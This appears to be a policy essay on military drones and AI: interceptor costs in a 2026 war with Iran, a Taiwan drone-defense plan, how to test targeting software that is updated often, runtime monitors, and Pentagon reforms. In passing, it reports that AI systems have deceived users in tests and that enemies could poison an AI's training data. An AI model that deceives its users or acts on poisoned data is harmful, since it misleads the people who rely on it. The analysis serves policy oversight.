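The brigade also changed how it identified targets. Crews had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect a drone, decide whether it was hostile and shoot. The standard procedure required them to identify the drone by its appearance or electronic signature before shooting, and in an early attack on a base in Syria this took so long that the drone got through. The brigade switched to a faster rule based on an object's location, direction, height and speed. Crews could shoot down an object if it was heading for the base like a known enemy drone, in airspace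 where no US aircraft was supposed to be.

That rule saved time, but it depended on friendly aircraft being where they were supposed to be. A damaged plane taking an unplanned route home might be mistaken for an enemy, much as the Patriot computer misidentified the Tornado in 2003. Friendly fire brought down a US F/A-18 during the Red Sea campaign against the Houthis, and the authors count the jet among the Navy's losses there.

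Slow human decisions can also be deadly. In January 2024 a drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. Radar had detected it, but investigators found that the crew had dismissed the signal as too distant, too slow, or possibly birds or trash. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend using AI to identify threats and coordinate defenses faster. Some crews had to work through as many as 14 menus and clicks before firing, a process they expect to fail against a swarm. Their demand for realistic trials should logically extend to AI that helps decide what to shoot, and those trials would have to include friendly aircraft that behave unexpectedly and better imitations of enemy drones.

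### The cost of shooting down a Shahed

Pettyjohn and Scharre both use the 2026 war with Iran as an example of the price problem. In the 39 days from February 28 to April 8, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones. Scharre compares a $4 million Patriot missile with a $35,000 Shahed, a ratio of about 114 to 1. He also cites recent estimates of $7,000 for a Shahed, which would raise the ratio to 571 to 1. The ratio is much lower for the Coyote and Merops, two cheaper interceptors.

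| Interceptor | Price | Cost relative to a $35,000 Shahed | Cost relative to a $7,000 Shahed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patriot missile | $4,000,000 | 114 times | 571 times |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 times | 18 times |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.43 times | 2.1 times |

At the higher Shahed price, Merops costs less than half as much as its target. But if it succeeds 43 percent of the time, the defender spends about $35,000 on interceptors for each Shahed destroyed, and the cost advantage disappears. Newer drones may lower the success rate. Russia has begun fitting Shaheds with jet engines. The jet-powered version flies at about 460 miles per hour, according to War on the Rocks, while Ukraine's propeller-driven interceptors reach at most 280. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes Merops as AI-powered, so anyone who buys it to save money also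 has to decide how much to trust its AI.

The 114-to-1 ratio is arithmetically correct but a poor summary of the war. Fortune (2026) gives a range of $20,000 to $50,000 for a Shahed, which would put the ratio between 80 and 200. An analyst quoted by Warrior Maven objects that a Patriot destroying a Shahed is "not really how the engagement is being fought". Defenders also use guns, rockets and fighter aircraft, and attackers lose many drones for each one that hits. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends roughly $350,000 on Shahed-type drones per target struck, or ten drones at Scharre's price.

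The ratio also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Iran destroyed an American E-3 radar plane that cost $300 million, and a $4 million missile that saved it would have been well worth the money. Running out of missiles is a more serious problem than their cost, because a country can borrow money but can't quickly replace the missiles it has fired. Scharre estimates that the United States used about half its Patriot missiles in the war and 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, and that replacing them will take years.

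### Drones that attack any ship they meet

In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, published shortly before the war with Iran, Pettyjohn and Campbell gave autonomy a much larger role. They borrowed the name from the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, who had spoken in 2024 of filling the strait with uncrewed weapons. The authors think the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States, because Taiwan can launch small, cheap drones from its own shore. The defense would start 80 kilometers out and grow denser as the Chinese fleet approached:

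- From 80 to 40 kilometers, long-range kamikaze drones, drone boats, underwater drones and cruise missiles would attack the fleet.
- From 40 to 5 kilometers, sea mines would slow the landing craft while drones attacked them.
- Over the last 5 kilometers and on the beach, soldiers would use FPV drones, rockets and short-range missiles against targets they could see.

Close to shore, much of this would be semi-autonomous: pilots would choose which landing craft to attack, with terminal guidance as a backup. Farther out, Pettyjohn and her coauthors assume that Taiwan would have neither reliable communications nor precise tracks of individual ships. It would need to know roughly where the fleet was and launch autonomous weapons that use their own sensors and "engage any ship that they encounter". Autonomous underwater drones might match a ship's sound or magnetic signature, or let several ships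 pass before attacking in the hope of hitting a valuable one. In 2024 Pettyjohn had reported limited use of AI in Ukraine and included simple autonomy among many recommendations, but the outer layer of the defense she proposed two years later could hardly work without autonomy.

The authors don't expect these drones to be very good individually. They estimate that a raid by 100 kamikaze drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships. If the drones had fairly low reliability and performance, as the estimate assumes, they alone would hit only two or three. They would mainly use up the fleet's interceptors and distract its crews so that more missiles got through. China has more than 140 major surface warships, so Taiwan would need many such raids. Taiwan's industry can make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, and the government's goal is 180,000 a year by 2028.

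The plan accepts wasted weapons and poorly chosen targets in exchange for "unrestricted strikes on any ship approaching Taiwan". Most ships heading for the island during an invasion might well be Chinese, but the main text gives no method for sparing a neutral freighter caught in the area or a Taiwanese vessel returning to port. Software that spared everything resembling a merchant ship would let part of the invasion through, because China plans to carry supplies on requisitioned civilian ships and the authors expect it to hide its amphibious ships among decoys and militia boats.

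### Does a cheap drone need less testing?

Pettyjohn's criticism of the prototype trials implies that even expendable drones need thorough testing, and she does not argue otherwise in these reports. Judging by her numbers, though, less testing seems reasonable for one kind of failure and badly mistaken for another.

Suppose a commander needs 800 working drones at $35,000 each. If 80 percent work, the commander must buy 1,000. If another year of trials and repairs raised that to 90 percent, 889 would be enough, saving about $3.9 million. A long test program would cost much more than that, and the enemy might invade during the year. When the only danger is that a drone will crash into the sea if it fails, buying spares can be the better choice.

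If a drone attacks the wrong ship, however, the damage doesn't depend on the drone's price. The attack could kill a neutral crew and anger a country whose help Taiwan needs. Buying spares also makes this failure more likely. If each working drone has a 0.2 percent chance of attacking a neutral ship, 1,000 drones will attack two on average, and 2,000 will attack four. If the drones share a software fault, the number could be far higher.

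Taiwan could therefore accept that many drones would fail to arrive, while still requiring strong evidence that those that did would attack the right targets. It could also reduce the risk of mistaken attacks without better software by warning merchant ships away, keeping its own vessels in port and launching only after the invasion fleet had sailed. Those precautions would work only if the drones stayed inside the area Taiwan had cleared. The parts that navigate without GPS and those that stop attacks outside that area would need especially thorough testing, even if the rest of the drone was cheap.

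## 2025–2026: Testing that keeps pace with fielding

Once a war begins, engineers may change a drone's targeting software every few days to deal with new jamming, decoys and camouflage. In *Safe and Effective*, published in March 2025, Josh Wallin proposes ways for the Pentagon to test such software as fast as it changes.

At the report's launch, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI center from 2018 to 2020, explained why the usual way of testing no longer works. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he recalled that the Air Force used to upgrade its command software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for development tests, operational tests and a gradual rollout. AI updates may arrive within hours or days. The military can't skip them, because the enemy adapts, and Shanahan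 thinks outdated AI could be worse than none. He therefore wants testing to continue from design until a system is retired, instead of being "one and done" before fielding.

### How much evidence an update can erase

This example uses standard statistics, and its drones are imaginary. Suppose a commander wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 drone in 1,000 will attack the wrong target. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. Testers need enough trials to push that chance down to 5 percent:

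n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So they need about 3,000 trials without a single failure. If a drone fails once, they need about 4,740 trials in total. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

A team running 100 trials a day would need a month to complete 3,000. If each trial destroyed a $35,000 drone, the drones alone would cost $105 million. Testers could avoid most of that cost by removing the warhead, disabling the final dive and recording what the drone would have attacked, though this would leave the last seconds of flight untested. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble wartime conditions, so 3,000 flights over the same dry road would provide much weaker evidence.

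After an update, the 3,000 trials strictly speaking describe software that the drone no longer runs. If engineers changed only the battery display, they can reasonably rely on the old results. If they retrained the image classifier to recognize a new decoy, they may also have changed how it classifies tractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that Directive 3000.09 requires new testing after any change to a system's operating state, including one caused by machine learning. If updates came weekly and each needed a month of trials, testers would fall behind immediately. And if each weekly update had a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year would be 41 percent.

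### What simulation and combat data can replace

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as an attack beside a crowded bus station. It is especially useful for checking whether an update has brought back an old fault. But 3,000 simulated successes show only how reliable the software is in the simulator, where any flaw, such as badly drawn smoke, would be repeated in every run.

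At the launch, Wallin gave the example of a dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In simulation, the program easily beat a human pilot. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. Many of the novel maneuvers that had excited the developers made the pilots switch it off and end the test.

Combat tests drones against real weather and real enemies, which a simulator lacks, but the records are patchy. A kamikaze drone destroys its own camera, and the jamming that makes autonomy useful can also block the video. Often nobody will know what the drone hit, and mistaken attacks may be the hardest to trace. Combat data also comes too late to prevent the first mistaken attack.

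Some evidence can stay valid after an update if engineers separate the parts of the software. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a system as it operates and intervenes if it breaks a limit. On the commander's drone, a simple monitor could block any attack outside a set area, regardless of the classifier's output. If engineers retrained the classifier but didn't change the monitor, much of the evidence for the monitor would still hold. However, the drone could still hit the wrong vehicle inside the area, and the monitor couldn't enforce the boundary without knowing the drone's position.

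### What Wallin recommends

At the launch, Wallin worried that the Pentagon could get "bogged down in process" by treating all AI alike, because a personnel program needs very different tests from a weapon. His report, as CNAS (2025) summarizes it, therefore recommends using a common set of characteristics to identify systems that raise new problems of assurance and upkeep. It also recommends broadening the Pentagon's test safety policies to cover AI and autonomy.

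The dogfighting trials help explain his advice on people. He wants operators to work with developers from early in a program, and he wants program offices, which manage the purchase, to talk with testers and operators early and continuously. He also wants developers to make the system explainable to its operators from the start, so that a drone pilot, for example, might see which features led the software to label a vehicle a tank. Operators who first use a system in its final tests may reject it when changes are already expensive. Ding found a similar problem with waterfall software.

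His other recommendations would give testers better evidence:

- Contracts should require companies to share more about how they designed and engineered a system. A tester who knows which parts an update touched can judge which trials to repeat.
- The Pentagon should provide common modeling and simulation tools and validate them, so that each program does not have to rely on its own simulator.
- It should turn its Responsible AI principles into rigorous metrics that testers can check. A principle that operators must be able to stop a misbehaving system could become a limit on the seconds between the order and the drone breaking off.

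These measures could make each retest quicker and better targeted, but officials would still have to decide how much confidence they need before calling a drone ready.

Continuous testing has wide support. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, urged a move away from testing tied to acquisition milestones. Finding people to do the testing is harder. Shanahan suggested training specialists within combat units, perhaps with a patch like a Top Gun graduate's, because sending every update to a central facility would take too long in a war. These specialists would see the enemy's latest tactics, but they would also serve under commanders who want updates immediately. Units would also have to pool their results, since one unit may never run enough trials to notice a rare fault.

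### When different companies' drones have to work together

In his May 2025 report, *Lessons in Learning*, Wallin examines autonomous systems that must work as a team. Human pilots from different units can rely on shared training, intuition and radio calls, but autonomous systems need coordination rules programmed in advance, even when competing companies built them (CNAS, 2025). Two drones that work perfectly alone might block each other's path or chase the same target while another escapes.

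The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten types of drone make 45 pairs, not counting larger groups, and an update to one type changes nine of those pairs. Wallin recommends giving leaders the power to require compatibility, and writing standards that do for machines what common training and procedures do for people. He also wants coordinated testing across programs, with shared simulation tools alongside live trials.

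In Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan, drones that attack any ship they meet would operate alongside Taiwan's own drone boats. Unless the software can recognize those boats, or commanders keep the two apart, some drones may attack their own side. Testing each product separately could miss this problem.

### The Pentagon's push for speed

While Wallin was asking for more continuous testing, the Pentagon was cutting its operational test office, which was best placed to check the results. The office independently judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions and reports to Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, its director also has a representative in the group that advises officials on autonomous weapons. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a restructuring that, according to War on the Rocks, cut the office's resources by 80 percent. The services still run their own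 tests, so the cut mainly weakened the outside check on their conclusions.

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy centered on speed. It created a "barrier removal board" that can waive requirements not set by law, which could in principle include testing rules that exist only as Pentagon policy.

President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, followed on June 5. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. That fairly describes the tone, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also makes assurance one of its four pillars and requires "rigorous" testing. It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and calls for a plan that should include an AI test range, if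 Congress provides the money.

NSPM-11 uses "assurance" more broadly than testers do. The term covers reliability and controllability, as well as guarantees that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or alter it without the government's approval. Those guarantees would not ensure that a drone identifies targets correctly.

The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews afterward. These reviews could help the policy keep up with the technology, but they also give officials a yearly chance to loosen it. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, so it is still unknown whether its testing rules will change.

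Congress should learn of any changes to the directive even if the public doesn't. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must tell the defense committees about changes within 30 days and give its reasons. It must also notify Congress of waivers and report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### What Scharre thinks is causing the delay

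Scharre supports much of this push. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (March 2026), he writes that the Pentagon's strategy "rightly focuses on speed" and calls it a fallacy to blame ethics or policy for slow adoption, which he attributes to bureaucracy, slow acquisition and military cultures that resist change. He also warns that enemies could poison training data or plant false information for AI to find, and recalls how the Army lost the use of the Patriot once commanders stopped trusting it. He concludes that assurance "will need to catch up".

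In June he argued more forcefully for speed, warning in Foreign Affairs that more determined rivals would eclipse the United States if it failed to adapt to drones and AI. Between the two, Foreign Policy published *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), which points out that general-purpose AI can fail in unfamiliar ways, that enemies can manipulate it, and that some systems have deceived their users in tests.

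The Pentagon's reforms fit Scharre's diagnosis. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes Hegseth's July order for a single manager for uncrewed systems who would report directly to top leadership. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is meant to address an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). It was still being set up on December 2, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that its organizers had just received their near-term deadlines. Replicator's shortfall also fits Scharre's diagnosis, since he traced it to factories and supply chains.

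Horowitz thinks officials' mistaken beliefs about Directive 3000.09 have slowed the services, so an ethics policy can cause delay even when its text doesn't require any. Correcting those beliefs would do less harm than weakening the policy. Poor testing can also cause delay. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that the Air Force could not successfully bring AI into its systems without much better ways to test it, and called for far more investment. On that view, cutting the test office could make the Pentagon slower.

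Scharre gives no figures for how many months programs lose to contracts, production, testing or policy review. The case that acquisition is a major obstacle is strong, but the case that policy hardly matters is weaker. He also doesn't say how far assurance may lag before fielding a weapon should be delayed. The lag may be harmless for a drone that only takes photographs, but with one that chooses targets, it exposes troops and civilians to risks nobody has measured.

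### Anthropic and the doubts about safeguards

Scharre wrote his March article during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and on February 27 the Pentagon rejected those limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards.

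The dispute is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the Pentagon could refuse to let a supplier set its rules and still enforce strict rules of its own. Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of large language models in autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon was neither using them that way nor discussing it. The cuts to the test office are much stronger evidence for Human Rights Watch's fear, because they weakened a safeguard inside the Pentagon. But Directive 3000.09 still required testing, and Congress had added reporting duties. If the new version of the directive drops the testing requirements, Human Rights Watch will have a far stronger case.

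Many officials see slow procedure as the greater danger. In October a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said the task force would not tolerate slow procedures while the threat was changing so quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The argument for speed is most persuasive in counter-drone defense, because drones are already killing soldiers and a base that waits for a better defense may have none. Hegseth's guidance addresses lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

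But a weapon that arrives quickly and fails doesn't protect the base, as the brigade with the prototype defenses discovered. Shanahan said at Wallin's launch that if fear of losing to China drives the Pentagon to field AI as fast as possible, troops will discover in battle that some systems don't work as intended. Officials could save months by approving contracts faster, without changing the trials.

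### Matching the tests to the degree of autonomy

In their October article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn define autonomy by how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. They argue that software on a weapon should do a narrow, well-defined job. A large language model would greatly expand the testing needed to prove that the weapon works, and it isn't yet clear what it would add in combat. A company that wants its drone in service quickly therefore has a reason to keep the software simple. Testers have far fewer situations to cover if the software only looks for large warships in a closed area than if it interprets a commander's written orders.

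They also criticize the Senate's draft defense bill, with its dozens of pages of detailed rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, as an example of policy shaped by misunderstanding. Detailed rules can go out of date quickly, but if the Pentagon is weakening its own independent checks, Congress has a reason to put some of them into law, where a barrier removal board can't waive them.

Their article distinguishes weapons from the AI that helps commanders choose targets earlier in an operation. Humans review the AI's recommendations and then assign weapons, which may or may not be autonomous. In the war with Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to synthesize intelligence, help prioritize targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such tools because they are not weapons. An operator could therefore fire a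 thoroughly tested missile at a building that poorly tested software had recommended. NSPM-11's testing requirement applies to these tools, so the standard methods due in October could matter more for them than anything in the new directive.
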